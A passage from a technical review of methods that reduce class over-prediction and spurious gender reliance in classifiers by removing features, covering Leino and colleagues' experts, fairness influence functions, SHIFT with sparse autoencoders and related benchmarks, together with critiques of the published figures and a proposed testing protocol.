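On average, recall rose from 0.46 to 0.81 when units were chosen by influence and to 0.57 when they were chosen by activation. The best experts chosen by influence used less than a quarter of the units, and as few as 1% of the units, about 41, could match the original network. Experts chosen by activation needed at least half of the units to match it, and their recall was zero when they kept only about 1%. Activation is a poor criterion because a unit can be very active without affecting the class being predicted.

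The 1% figure applies to one class at a time. Forty-one units can match the network at separating chainsaws from everything else, but not at classifying all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Matching the network also doesn't always require good performance, since the original network missed 86% of the chainsaws.

Precision was 1.0 in every case, so the networks never assigned one of these classes to a picture of something else. Without false positives, B is minus the share of false negatives. The original network predicted "chainsaw" only 14% as often as it should have, and the expert predicted it 71% as often, so keeping only influential units reduced the under-prediction.

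It is less clear that the expert recognises chainsaws better. Removing units that support other classes makes the network more likely to answer "chainsaw", much as lowering the threshold for that class would. The perfect precision counts against this explanation, but Leino and colleagues don't report how many pictures of other classes they tested, and high precision is easy to keep when there are few such pictures. They also didn't compare the experts with a network that had a raised intercept for the class.

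### Features behind a gap between groups

Influence contains no information about groups. To see why this matters, consider an invented insurance model whose score is 3 × fitness + 1 × income. For a linear score, the gap between the average scores of two groups is

Σ wⱼ × (average of feature j in group A − average of feature j in group B)

If average fitness is the same in both groups and average income is 0.5 higher in group A, the gap is 0.5. Fitness has three times the influence of income but adds nothing to the gap.

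Contributions can also cancel between features or within a single feature. *Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models* (2020) shows that a feature with a net contribution of zero can still affect the overall gap, for instance if it favours one group over part of its range and the other group elsewhere.

Maughan, Ngong and Near (2022), in *Prediction Sensitivity*, add group information to the gradient. They train a second model to predict the protected attribute. For each feature, they multiply the size of the classifier's gradient by the size of the second model's gradient, then add up the products. A feature counts only if it affects the prediction and helps reveal the group. The method needs group labels for training but not afterwards, so it can check individual predictions in a deployed system. However, it ignores signs, so it does not show which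 group a feature favours. It also depends on feature scale even more than influence does, because changing a feature's unit changes both gradients.

### Fairness influence functions

*How Biased are Your Features?* (Ghosh, Basu and Meel, 2023) divides the gap between two groups' approval rates among features. The method starts from the fact that if a classifier approves a share p of a group, its yes-or-no decisions in that group have variance p(1 − p). Dividing this variance by 1 − p gives p, so the gap equals the difference between the two groups' variances, each divided by that group's 1 − p.

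Next, they split each group's variance among the features. A feature's part, V, is the variance in the approval rate as that feature changes, averaged over the other features. A pair's part is the variance that the two explain together beyond what each explains alone, and larger combinations work the same way. The fairness influence of a feature or combination S is

V_A(S)/(1 − p_A) − V_B(S)/(1 − p_B)

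where A is the group with the highest approval rate and B the group with the lowest. These values add up to the gap. A positive value means that S widens the gap, at least in this accounting.

Ghosh and colleagues illustrate the method with a decision tree for health insurance that approves 69.5% of young applicants and 16.5% of elderly ones, a gap of 0.53. The method attributes 0.355 of this gap to fitness, 0.098 to income and 0.055 to their combination. They then lower the income threshold for less fit applicants from 0.69 to 0.55, which reduces the gap to 0.001. The method still attributes 0.322 to fitness, but it now attributes −0.388 to income, which offsets the effect of fitness.

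A feature can determine every decision and still have no fairness influence. In a hypothetical case, an insurer approves exactly those applicants who pass a fitness test, and half of each group passes. The approval rate is 50% in both groups. Each scaled variance is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5, so the fairness influence of fitness is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.

The result changes if the insurer also requires a minimum income, which 80% of group A and 40% of group B have, independently of fitness:

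| | Group A | Group B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Scaled variance due to fitness | 0.267 | 0.050 | +0.217 |
| Scaled variance due to income | 0.067 | 0.075 | −0.008 |
| Scaled variance due to the combination | 0.067 | 0.075 | −0.008 |

The method attributes the whole gap to fitness, although the groups are equally fit and differ only in income. Passing the test raises the chance of approval from 0 to 80% in group A but only from 0 to 40% in group B, so the variance due to fitness is larger in group A.

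Using these values to choose which feature to delete would widen the gap between the groups' approval rates. Without the fitness requirement, the rates would be 80% and 40%, which doubles the gap. Without the income requirement, both rates would be 50%. The values describe how decisions vary within each group, so one has to test the effect of a deletion directly.

The method also fails to detect perfect proxies for the protected attribute. A feature with one value throughout group A and another throughout group B does not vary within either group, so its fairness influence is zero. If such a feature determines every prediction, the gap is 1. Ghosh and colleagues then assign zero influence to every feature and attribute the whole gap to the protected attribute, even though the classifier might never have received it as an input.

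Other methods divide up unfairness differently. *Shapley meets Rawls* (2026) uses Shapley-type values, a game theory method for dividing a total among contributors. *Fairness seen as Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) uses variance-based measures like those of Ghosh and colleagues, but applies them to the protected attribute itself.

When there are many features, Ghosh and colleagues have to estimate the variances by fitting smooth curves to the classifier's outputs, usually only for single features and small combinations. On COMPAS, the number of prior offences contributed most to the gap between Caucasian and non-Caucasian defendants. Sex and age had almost no fairness influence on their own but contributed substantially in combination with each other and with other features. The estimates can miss part of the gap. After an attack on the training data raised the gap from 0.174 to 0.502,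 the estimates added up to only 0.418.

Fairness influence also explains the whole gap in predictions, including the part already present in the true labels, so it does not isolate group-level bias amplification. Ghosh and colleagues define another version that compares people with the same true label. This version divides gaps in error rates among the features, so it is better suited to finding the features behind those gaps.

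## Removing features to reduce over-prediction of a class

Leino and colleagues propose two methods, feature parity and experts, that use feature influence to reduce class-level bias amplification, B. Both set some last-layer weights of a trained model to zero, without retraining. If most of the overweighted weak features increase the score of one class, removing some of them should reduce over-prediction of that class.

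### The two algorithms

Feature parity gives both classes the same number of features:

1. Compute each feature's influence on the output for class 1. In the last layer, this gives the same order as the signed weights.
2. Count the features with positive influence, which point towards class 1, and those with negative influence, which point towards class 0.
3. In the class that has more features, delete the feature whose influence is closest to zero.
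4. Repeat step 3 until both classes have equally many features.
5. Correct the intercept for the deleted features.

This procedure never measures B. It relies on the assumption that the class with more features is the one the model over-predicts.

The second method builds experts, as in the ImageNet experiment, but looks for the one with the smallest |B| instead of the best recall:

1. Rank the features from the most positive influence to the most negative.
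2. Keep the α features at the top and the β features at the bottom, and set all other weights to zero.
3. Reject this expert if it makes more errors on the training set than the original model.
4. Otherwise, estimate its B.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every combination of α and β, and choose the expert with the smallest |B|. If several are tied, take the most accurate.

The search always has a solution, because keeping every feature satisfies the condition in step 3. The search is also feasible for large models. One of the datasets has 5,966 features, which gives about nine million combinations of α and β, a tiny fraction of all possible subsets.

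### A worked example

Suppose two classes are equally common and a model has five features. Each class has one strong feature that points towards it, and the other three features are weak and point towards class 1. Training has given the weak features two to three times their optimal weight and left the intercept at zero.

| Feature | Mean in class 0 | Mean in class 1 | Variance | Optimal weight | Trained weight |
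|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, towards class 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Strong, towards class 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Weak A | 0 | 1 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Weak B | 0 | 1 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Weak C | 0 | 1 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

If the features are normal and independent within each class, scores average 2.5 in class 1 and −1 in class 0, with a standard deviation of 2.4 in each. The model correctly classifies 85% of class 1 but assigns 34% of class 0 to class 1. Its B is 9.4 points and its accuracy is 75.5%.

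Four features point towards class 1 and one towards class 0. Feature parity therefore deletes C, then B, then A, and keeps the two strong features.

These deletions change the average score. Deleting feature j removes the term wⱼxⱼ, which contributes wⱼ times the feature's mean on average. To keep the average score the same, one has to add this amount back:

new intercept = old intercept + Σ wⱼ × (mean of feature j), summed over the deleted features

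The result is the same as replacing each deleted feature with its mean. In the example, every feature averages 0.5 across the two classes, so the correction is 0.5 × (0.6 + 0.5 + 0.4) = 0.75.

Leino and colleagues write that they subtract this product. Subtracting would be right if the constant were a threshold that the weighted sum has to exceed, but their formula for the model adds the constant to the sum, as the one here does, so the sign in their description is probably a mistake. The sign makes no difference for standardised features, because their means are zero.

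The table shows what each choice does to the example.

| Model | Intercept | B | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five features | 0 | 9.4 points | 75.5% |
| Two strong features, no correction | 0 | 0 | 76.0% |
| Two strong features, correction added | 0.75 | 16.1 points | 73.1% |
| Two strong features, correction subtracted | −0.75 | −16.1 points | 73.1% |
| All five features, only the intercept moved | −0.75 | 0 | 76.5% |

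Using the correct sign makes the skew worse here because the correction preserves the average score, which the intercept had made 0.75 too high. With the weak features gone, scores vary less, so the same excess pushes more cases of class 0 over the threshold. If the intercept had been right before the deletion, at −0.75, the correction would have kept B at zero, and omitting it would have produced a B of −16.1 points. Because the correction does not fix a wrong intercept, it is safer to set the intercept again on held-out data after deleting features.

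Moving the intercept alone gives the highest accuracy in the table. The weak features still provide some information about the class, even when they have too much weight.

The expert search also finds the two strong features. With β = 1, the results are:

| α | B | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (the original model) | 9.4 points | 75.5% |
| 3 | 7.7 points | 74.8% |
| 2 | 4.9 points | 74.5% |
| 1 | 0 | 76.0% |
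| 0 | −17.1 points | 67.1% |

All experts with β = 0 are less than 70% accurate. If we use these long-run accuracies in place of training-set accuracy, only α = 4 and α = 1 satisfy the accuracy condition, and the search picks α = 1. Deleting one feature at a time and stopping when accuracy fell would have missed this solution.

The example favours both methods because the weak features still have smaller weights than the strong ones. If training had raised feature A's weight to 1.2, both methods would have ranked A above the strong feature for class 1, and feature parity would have deleted the strong feature and kept A. Ranking features by trained weight is least reliable when training has overestimated the weak features most, which is when the methods are meant to be used.

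### The published experiments

Leino and colleagues tested the methods with logistic regression on seven real datasets and one synthetic dataset, and with VGG16 networks on two image datasets. The seven real datasets all have many features and include gene measurements from cancer studies (colon and prostate), mass-spectrometry data (arcene and micromass) and newsgroup posts about PCs or Macs. For each dataset, they made one random split into training and test data, trained the model 20 times with SGD and averaged the results.

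One network distinguished birds from frogs in CIFAR-10, two classes chosen because a network trained on all ten had shown the largest disparity between them. The other predicted whether celebrity photographs in CelebA were labeled "attractive".

For comparison, Leino and colleagues also trained logistic regressions with L1 regularisation, which adds a penalty proportional to Σ|wⱼ| to the loss. This penalty also removes features, by setting many weights to exactly zero, but it does so during training, while the remaining weights can still adapt. They chose the penalty's strength by the same criteria as α and β. They did not apply it to the networks because of the resources tuning would require.

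Each table cell gives B, then accuracy, both in per cent. The dataset sizes come from the conference version of the paper.

| Dataset (examples) | Original | Feature parity | Expert | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (202,599) | 7.7 / 79.6 | 7.7 / 79.6 | 0.2 / 79.9 | – |
| CIFAR-10, birds and frogs (12,000) | 1.8 / 93.0 | 1.7 / 93.1 | 0.4 / 94.0 | – |
| Prostate (102) | 47.3 / 52.7 | 47.2 / 52.8 | 10.0 / 90.2 | 28.1 / 71.3 |
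| Colon (62) | 23.1 / 58.5 | 22.9 / 58.7 | 22.6 / 58.7 | 35.5 / 64.5 |
| Arcene (200) | 2.7 / 68.9 | 0.6 / 69.0 | 1.2 / 74.2 | 1.7 / 69.4 |
| Micromass (571) | 0.68 / 98.4 | 0.66 / 98.4 | 0.69 / 98.4 | 0.68 / 98.4 |
| PC/Mac (3,289) | 1.6 / 89.0 | 1.6 / 89.0 | 1.4 / 88.0 | 1.6 / 89.0 |
| Synthetic (100) | 24.1 / 74.9 | 17.2 / 77.9 | 23.6 / 74.8 | 5.7 / 71.4 |

The experts produced the best results. On CelebA they almost eliminated the skew, and on the prostate data they turned a useless classifier into a good one. On a dataset about smokers, B fell from 47.4% to 8.0% while accuracy rose from 50% to 59%.

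Feature parity reduced bias much less, mainly because most of the real models had little asymmetry to correct. In the CelebA network, 50.2% of the 4,096 units pointed towards "attractive", so parity required deleting only about 16 of them.

The prostate result is hard to reconcile with the theory behind the methods. The original model over-predicted class 1, assigning nearly every case to it, but only 44.4% of its features pointed towards that class. Feature asymmetry therefore can't explain the skew in the dataset where removing features helped most. The model may simply have been badly fitted, since it learned so little from thousands of gene measurements.

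By contrast, Leino and colleagues built the synthetic data to have exactly the weak, one-sided features that the theory describes, yet the experts lowered B by only half a point, probably because the ranking failed. With 1,000 weak features and at most 100 training examples, some weak features will by chance receive larger weights than the strong ones, and the experts keep them.

The published |B| of 17.2% for feature parity on the synthetic data is also puzzling. Only one feature pointed towards class 0, so parity should leave one feature on each side. The 1,000 deleted features had contributed so much to the average score that adding their contribution to the intercept would put every case in class 1, and subtracting it would put every case in class 0. Either way, |B| would be about 50%. Leino and colleagues may have left the intercept unchanged in this experiment or stopped before reaching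 parity.

### L1 regularisation as a rival

L1 regularisation removed far more of the skew on the synthetic data than either of the new methods, but accuracy fell from 74.9% to 71.4%. False positives fell from 24.6% to 17.2% of all cases, while false negatives rose from 0.5% to 11.5%. More than half of the reduction in B therefore came from additional false negatives, which offset the remaining false positives.

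On the colon data, L1 raised B from 23.1% to 35.5% and accuracy from 58.5% to 64.5%. These are the figures for a model that always predicts the majority class, which makes up 64.5% of the data. A strong enough penalty produces this model by removing every feature and leaving only the intercept, so the accuracy gain doesn't reflect better use of the features. The original model, feature parity and the experts were all less accurate on the colon data than this model.

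Other work supports the idea that strong regularisation can cause this kind of skew. Cunningham and Delany (2020), in *Underestimation Bias and Underfitting in Machine Learning*, divided the number of positive predictions by the number of actual positives in the data, which gives a ratio version of B. On data about reoffending, they compared a decision tree limited to 30 leaves with one that had more than 1,300. The small tree was more accurate on new cases but under-predicted reoffending more. Blanzeisky and Cunningham (2021), in *Algorithmic Factors Influencing Bias in Machine Learning*, varied the strength of regularisation in four types of classifier on simulated university admissions. Stronger regularisation made the classifiers predict fewer admissions for the disadvantaged group than the data contained.

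Leino and colleagues searched for an L1 penalty that reduced B without harming accuracy, but on the test data for the colon and synthetic datasets, B rose in one and accuracy fell in the other. Meeting the criteria during the search did not guarantee meeting them on new data. The same could happen with experts, since their accuracy condition uses the training set.

### Mistakes and noise in the results

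The PC/Mac data is a counterexample to the claim in Leino and colleagues' abstract that their methods "consistently lead to reduced bias without harming accuracy". Feature parity made no difference there at the reported precision, and the experts reduced B by 0.2 points but lowered accuracy by 1 point. The experts also lowered accuracy by 0.1 points on the synthetic data.

Several figures in the text of the paper disagree with the results table:

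- The text gives the original accuracy on the prostate data as 57.7%, the table as 52.7%.
- The text puts the reduction in B on CelebA at 95% in one place and 98% in another. The table implies 97%.
- The text describes L1 as never removing as much skew as the new methods, but L1 has the lowest B on the synthetic data.
- The text counts two datasets on which experts did not have the lowest B. The table has three: arcene, micromass and synthetic.

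In the current version of the paper, the table gives the prostate expert a B of 10.0% and an accuracy of 90.2%. This is impossible, because B can't exceed the error rate, which would be 9.8%. The conference version by Leino and colleagues has 9.8% for both B and the error rate. If that figure is right, all of the expert's remaining errors are false positives, so shifting the threshold further might still improve it.

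These slips don't undermine the main results, but the small test sets make several of the differences meaningless. Leino and colleagues do not report the size of their test sets. If they held out a third of the data, the colon test set had about 21 cases, and the standard error of B was about 13 points. The reduction from 23.1% to 22.6% is then a tenth of one case. Averaging over 20 training runs does not reduce this sampling error, because every run used the same test cases.

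Under the same assumption, the arcene test set had about 67 cases, and the original B of 2.7% was less than half its standard error of 6.8 points, so there was no clear skew to remove. The gain in accuracy from 68.9% to 74.2% amounts to three or four more correct cases. On PC/Mac, with about 1,100 test cases, the one-point drop in accuracy could also be due to chance, so the data don't show whether removing features did harm.

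The prostate improvement is much too large to be explained by chance in the test set, since it means that about 13 of 34 additional cases were correct. CelebA has so many pictures that chance can't explain the fall from 7.7% to 0.2% either. However, Leino and colleagues report repeated training runs only for logistic regression, so it is unclear how much the result would vary between networks.

### The missing threshold baseline

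Leino and colleagues compared their methods with the original model at its original threshold. They did not test keeping every feature and moving only the threshold, a simple change that removed nearly all of the measured amplification in the COCO study.

In the original CelebA network, false positives made up about 14% of all pictures and false negatives about 6%. In the expert, both were about 10%. The expert therefore exchanged one kind of error for the other, as a higher threshold would. We can roughly estimate what a higher threshold would achieve by assuming that the original scores were approximately normal with the same spread in both classes. The class averages would then be 1.72 standard deviations apart, and a threshold halfway between them would bring B close to zero with an accuracy of 80.5%, slightly better than the expert's 79.9%.

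By this estimate, removing features did not reduce accuracy relative to the original network, but it may have left accuracy 0.6 points lower than a better threshold would have. The same calculation for birds and frogs gives 93.2% accuracy after moving the threshold, below the expert's 94.0%, so deleting units may have had a real benefit there.

An expert search can also move the threshold indirectly. Units in VGG16's hidden layers never have negative activations, so deleting units that point towards "attractive" lowers the score of every picture on which they are active. Leino and colleagues describe the intercept correction only for feature parity. If they did not correct the experts' intercepts, each choice of α and β would shift the average score by a different amount. The CelebA network has about 4.2 million such choices, so the search could adjust the threshold very finely. A low B would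 then not be evidence that the deleted units were weak or that they caused the skew.

Moving the threshold is not always enough. In *SMOTE for high-dimensional class-imbalanced data*, Blagus and Lusa (2013) simulated data with 1,000 variables and 80 training examples and found that most classifiers strongly favoured the larger class. Adjusting the threshold greatly reduced this skew for support vector machines and random forests, but only slightly for logistic regression with L1 or L2 regularisation. Selecting 40 of the variables reduced the skew for most classifiers. This supports removing features in some cases, although their selection method does not use the weights of a trained model or search for a low B.

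### Which data guided the search

The search minimises |B|, but Leino and colleagues do not report which sample they used to estimate it.

The training set would be a poor choice for measuring B during the search. With far more features than examples, a logistic regression can often fit every training example. Its B on those examples is then zero, however skewed its predictions are on new ones, so the search would have nothing to improve.

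Using the test set would be worse, because the reported B would be the lowest of many values computed on the same cases. On a test set of a few dozen cases, false positives and false negatives are likely to cancel by chance for some of the millions of combinations. The remaining skews of 22.6% on colon and about 10% on prostate suggest that this did not happen, although the accuracy condition might have excluded the experts with the lowest B. A separate validation set would avoid both problems.

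Selecting on the test data can also inflate accuracy. Boulesteix and Strobl (2009), in *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation*, measured this effect on gene data from colon and prostate cancer studies. They shuffled the class labels so that the genes contained no information about them, evaluated 124 classifiers by cross-validation and kept the best result. The median error of the best classifier was 31% for colon and 41% for prostate. Always predicting the larger class would give errors of 35.5% and 49%, based on the class proportions in Leino and colleagues' versions of these datasets. Choosing the best of 124 useless classifiers appeared to improve accuracy by about 5 to 8 points, similar to the gain on arcene.

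### Later uses of the idea

There seems to be no published replication of Leino and colleagues' results. The nearest successors apply the same general idea to language models.

Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *UniBias*, studied language models that classify a text after seeing a few labelled examples in the prompt. Such models can prefer one label regardless of the text. The researchers looked for the responsible parts among the model's attention heads, which move information between words, and the vectors in its feedforward layers, which process each word separately. They removed a part if its output

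- was closely related to the label words
- favoured some labels over others
- hardly changed from one text to another.

They set the cut-offs for these criteria with a grid search on 20 labelled examples per class, choosing the combination that gave the labels the most balanced average scores.

Unlike Leino and colleagues, they also tested calibration, which adjusts a model's output probabilities without changing the model itself. Across 12 datasets, removing components raised the average accuracy of the 2023 model Llama-2 7b from 67.1% to 70.5%. The best calibration method raised it to 68.7%, about half as large a gain. On four of the datasets, at least one calibration method did better than removal.

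The third criterion helps explain why calibration comes so close. Deleting a component that adds almost the same amount to a label's score for every text is similar to changing that label's intercept, though not identical, because later layers also process the component's output.

Zhou and colleagues report accuracy but not B, so their results do not directly test whether removal reduces over-prediction. Researchers still use the method for comparison, for example in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026), which is about models that prefer certain answer letters in multiple-choice questions.

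A recent negative result shows why it is also useful to compare against random removals. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026) describes attempts to reduce social unfairness in language models by switching off attention heads with high bias scores. All the usable selections moved the answers slightly or clearly towards unfairness. Switching off random heads from the same layers moved refusals in both directions. In one other case, unfairness appeared to fall, but 31% of the model's answers could no longer be classified, so the researchers excluded the result. Social unfairness is a different problem from over-predicting a class, but in both cases a random control shows whether removing highly ranked components has a different effect from removing random ones.

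### A protocol for testing removal

The following procedure assumes that the original model has converged on standardised features.

1. Divide the data into training, selection and test sets. Fit the model on the first, choose α, β and the intercept on the second, and use the third only once. For small datasets, use nested cross-validation, which Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, tested as a remedy for optimistic error estimates. An inner loop makes all the choices and an outer loop measures the result on cases the inner loop has not seen. With only 62 examples, as in the colon data, the standard error of B would still be almost 8 points.

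2. Prepare several rivals on the selection set: the original model with only its threshold moved, the best expert with its intercept set again, and a model with L1 regularisation. Apply the same accuracy condition to all of them, using the selection set. Include a rule that always predicts the larger class, since a model that can't beat it has learned nothing useful.

3. Build random experts that keep the same numbers of positive and negative features as the chosen one, and set their intercepts in the same way. If they do equally well, the influence ranking has contributed nothing.

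4. On the test set, report the share of each true class that the model gets wrong, along with B and accuracy. In the CelebA experiment, accuracy hardly changed, but the network missed about 20% of the pictures labelled "attractive" after the removal, compared with 13% before. Someone who depends on that class would want to know this.

5. Give intervals for the changes as well as for the final values. If removal changes u of n test predictions from class 1 to class 0, and v from class 0 to class 1, B changes by (v − u)/n, with a standard error of

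   √(u + v − (u − v)²/n) / n

Suppose that u = 60 and v = 20 among 1,000 cases. B falls by 4 points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 5.7. If 45 of the 80 changes correct a mistake and 35 create one, accuracy rises by 1 point, with a 95% interval from a loss of 0.8 to a gain of 2.8. B clearly falls, but we can claim that accuracy is unharmed only if a loss of 0.8 points would be acceptable.

6. Repeat the whole procedure with different random seeds and data splits. *RBCorr* (2026), which corrects the preferences of language models for certain answers at the output, provides a useful example. Its results are medians over 100 corrections, each based on a different set of 100 examples.

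7. Choose removal only if it is more accurate than the moved threshold at a similar B, or if it makes fewer errors on the class that matters most. If the two perform equally well, move the threshold, because it is easier to explain and to reverse.

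## Removing features that carry a protected or spurious attribute

Choosing the expert with the lowest B doesn't help when a classifier relies on gender, because the classifier's errors can cancel out, as in the example of the painters. A model that labels every man a professor and every woman a nurse has a B of zero on a test set with equal numbers of men and women in each profession, yet it misclassifies every female professor and every male nurse.

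Repairing this model requires knowing which features carry gender. This information can come from group labels, a person who inspects the features, or the pattern of the model's errors.

### SHIFT: a person decides which features to remove

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) built a classifier much like this one. They trained it only on the male professors and female nurses in Bias in Bios, a dataset of short biographies labelled with profession and gender. Gender predicted profession perfectly in these examples, so nothing in the data showed which of the two the classifier should learn. Giving more weight to female professors and male nurses was impossible because the training data had none.

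The classifier was a linear layer on top of Pythia-70M, a small language model. On a balanced test set, its predictions matched the person's profession 61.9% of the time and their gender 87.4% of the time. These figures imply that it was right for 99% of the male professors and female nurses but only about 24% of the female professors and male nurses. The errors on the last two groups almost cancelled, so B is less than half a percentage point.

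Their repair method, SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), has five steps:

1. Split the model's activations into readable features with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a list of activations as

   activations = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + constant + error

Each direction vᵢ is a feature, and fᵢ is its strength in a given text. The dictionary had 64 times as many features as activations, but a penalty during training kept most of the strengths at zero for any one word. Marks and colleagues trained autoencoders at several places in every layer.

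2. Estimate how much the classifier's loss would change if each feature were zero. Running the model again for every feature would take too long, so SHIFT multiplies the change in the feature, 0 − fᵢ, by the gradient of the loss, averaged over ten points between zero and the actual value. It adds up the effects over the words of a biography and averages them over biographies. This left 67 features with a substantial effect.

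3. Judge each feature. The researchers looked at the passages in a general text collection that activated it most, and at the words whose probability changed most when they switched it off. They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to profession, including some that promoted female-associated words in biographies of women.

4. Set those 55 features to zero.

5. Optionally, train the classifier further on the same biographies.

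Because step 2 multiplies the gradient by the activation, it measures a feature's contribution and not its influence in Leino and colleagues' sense.

| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 neurons ablated | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
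| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

A gender accuracy of 50% is the goal, since it means that the predictions reveal nothing about gender on this test set.

The retrained classifier provides the best evidence that the ablation worked. Retraining used the same male professors and female nurses, so any remaining gender information would have helped the classifier lower its loss, but its gender accuracy stayed close to chance.

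B would have been a poor guide here, because choosing the lowest B could have meant rejecting a repair that tripled worst-group accuracy. The published accuracies imply that after the ablation and before retraining, B was at least about half a point and possibly as much as 8 points, so it was probably higher than in the original classifier.

Choosing the features by human judgement reduced accuracy very little. When Marks and colleagues instead used the balanced data to pick the 55 features with the largest effect on gender accuracy, removing them gave the same profession accuracy, 88.5%. (The worst-group accuracy printed for that version, 62.9%, must be a mistake if the four groups were equally large, because the other figures then imply at least 68%.) However, the researchers judged the features themselves and knew that gender was the unwanted attribute, so someone who did not know what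 to look for might do worse.

### Why neurons did not work

Marks and colleagues abandoned their attempt to run SHIFT on neurons, the network's own units, because they could interpret almost none of them. Crowdworkers rated the readability of the most important autoencoder features for this task at an average of 81.5 out of 100, compared with 36.0 for the most important neurons.

The neuron version in the table therefore had an advantage over SHIFT but still did much worse. The researchers used gender labels from the balanced data to choose its 55 neurons, and they replaced each neuron's activation with its average value.

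Part of this difference may come from the number of units removed. In the same paper's experiments on grammar, fewer than 100 nodes, mostly autoencoder features, accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. So removing 55 neurons is probably a smaller change than removing 55 features. A fairer comparison would vary the number of neurons, though removing hundreds of them would probably also damage the features for profession.

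### An automated removal score

Judging features by hand is slow. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, turned SHIFT into an automatic test of how well an autoencoder separates concepts. They rank features with a probe, which is a linear classifier that predicts one property from the activations:

attribution = (feature direction · probe weights) × (mean strength in one class − mean strength in the other)

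Suppose one unit of a feature adds 0.5 to a gender probe's score, and the feature's mean strength is 2.0 in women's biographies and 0.4 in men's. The feature's attribution is then 0.5 × (2.0 − 0.4) = 0.8.

In one version of the test, the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced the human. It agreed moderately with human labels, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Leaving out its judgements made little difference to how autoencoders compared, since scores with and without them had a correlation of 0.81.

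A benchmark from the following year, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, uses no judge at all. It trains the probe on gender labels, sets the features with the largest attribution to zero and computes the spurious correlation removal score:

score = (accuracy after ablation − accuracy before) / (accuracy of an unbiased classifier − accuracy before)

A score of 0 means no improvement and 1 means a complete repair. For SHIFT without retraining, the accuracies in the table give a score of (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86. The neuron version scores 0.44. Because the score uses overall accuracy, it can be high even when the classifier still does badly on one group. The same calculation with worst-group accuracy gives 0.76 for SHIFT.

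The benchmark uses gender as the spurious attribute for four pairs of professions and review sentiment for four pairs of product categories. Its main results are for removing 20 features, few enough for a person to check.

Most types of autoencoder scored worse at isolating gender in Gemma-2-2B as their dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features. In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues suspect that large dictionaries split a concept into many narrow features, so removing a few leaves the rest in place. A general feature can also have gaps. One that responds to words starting with "S", for example, may miss an arbitrary 5% of them because more specific features respond to those words instead. Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn broad and narrow features together, scored best and generally improved with size, but this advantage did not appear in the smaller Pythia-160M.

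In *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) combined eight autoencoders in two ways. Naive bagging uses autoencoders that differ only in their starting weights, while boosting trains each one to reconstruct what the earlier ones missed. They compared both methods with one large autoencoder that had the same total number of features, and removed 20 features each time.

| Professions | One large autoencoder | Naive bagging | Boosting |
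|---|---|---|---|
| Professor and nurse | 0.047 | 0.021 | 0.066 |
| Architect and journalist | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.013 |
| Surgeon and psychologist | 0.037 | 0.014 | 0.045 |
| Attorney and teacher | 0.021 | 0.003 | 0.029 |

Naive bagging probably fails because several of the eight autoencoders learn similar gender features, so removing 20 features leaves some of the copies in place. Boosting had the highest average for every pair, but its 95% intervals overlap those of the single large autoencoder.

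All these scores are small. At the accuracies in the SHIFT experiment, a score of 0.066 would mean a gain of only two percentage points. Gadgil and colleagues used the same language model as Marks and colleagues, but they removed fewer features, worked at a single layer and trained their autoencoders on 100 million words and word fragments instead of about two billion. They also used the standard type of autoencoder, which came last on this test in SAEBench. SHIFT's success therefore does not extend to every autoencoder.

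### CircuitLasso and larger models

Step 2 of SHIFT needs many gradient calculations, which take a lot of compute in large models. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaces this step with a regression. Its method, CircuitLasso, runs the model once on each biography, records the autoencoder features at one layer and fits a linear model that predicts the profession from them. An L1 penalty sets most of the linear model's weights to zero. A person then looks through the features with the largest weights and removes those related to gender.

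CircuitLasso's search took 107 seconds on the nine-billion-parameter model Gemma-2-9B, compared with 908 for SHIFT. Neither figure includes the time a person spends reading features, which is likely to be longer. CircuitLasso selected 59 features and SHIFT 71, so the reading would take about as long with either method.

The results on the Gemma models also show how much SHIFT can depend on its optional last step. Each cell gives profession accuracy, then worst-group accuracy, in per cent.

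| Method | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 / 24.4 | 69.6 / 4.1 | 70.8 / 23.4 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 / 76.0 | 72.8 / 43.7 | 77.1 / 67.9 |
| CircuitLasso | 90.5 / 75.8 | 77.5 / 50.5 | 81.5 / 69.8 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 / 89.0 | 94.2 / 92.4 | 96.0 / 90.3 |
| CircuitLasso with retraining | 94.2 / 88.7 | 95.1 / 92.9 | 96.9 / 91.5 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 / 67.7 | 90.1 / 86.8 | 94.7 / 91.5 |

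Without retraining, the classifier for Gemma-2-2B still misclassified 56.3% of the people in its worst group after SHIFT and 49.5% after CircuitLasso. Retraining raised accuracy to about 95%, so the information about profession was still there, but the classifier's weights no longer suited the remaining features.

A misplaced intercept could explain part of the loss. Setting dozens of features to zero changes the average score, just as deleting last-layer units does, and can push many cases over the threshold. Resetting the intercept would be simpler than retraining all the weights, but the comparison does not include this.

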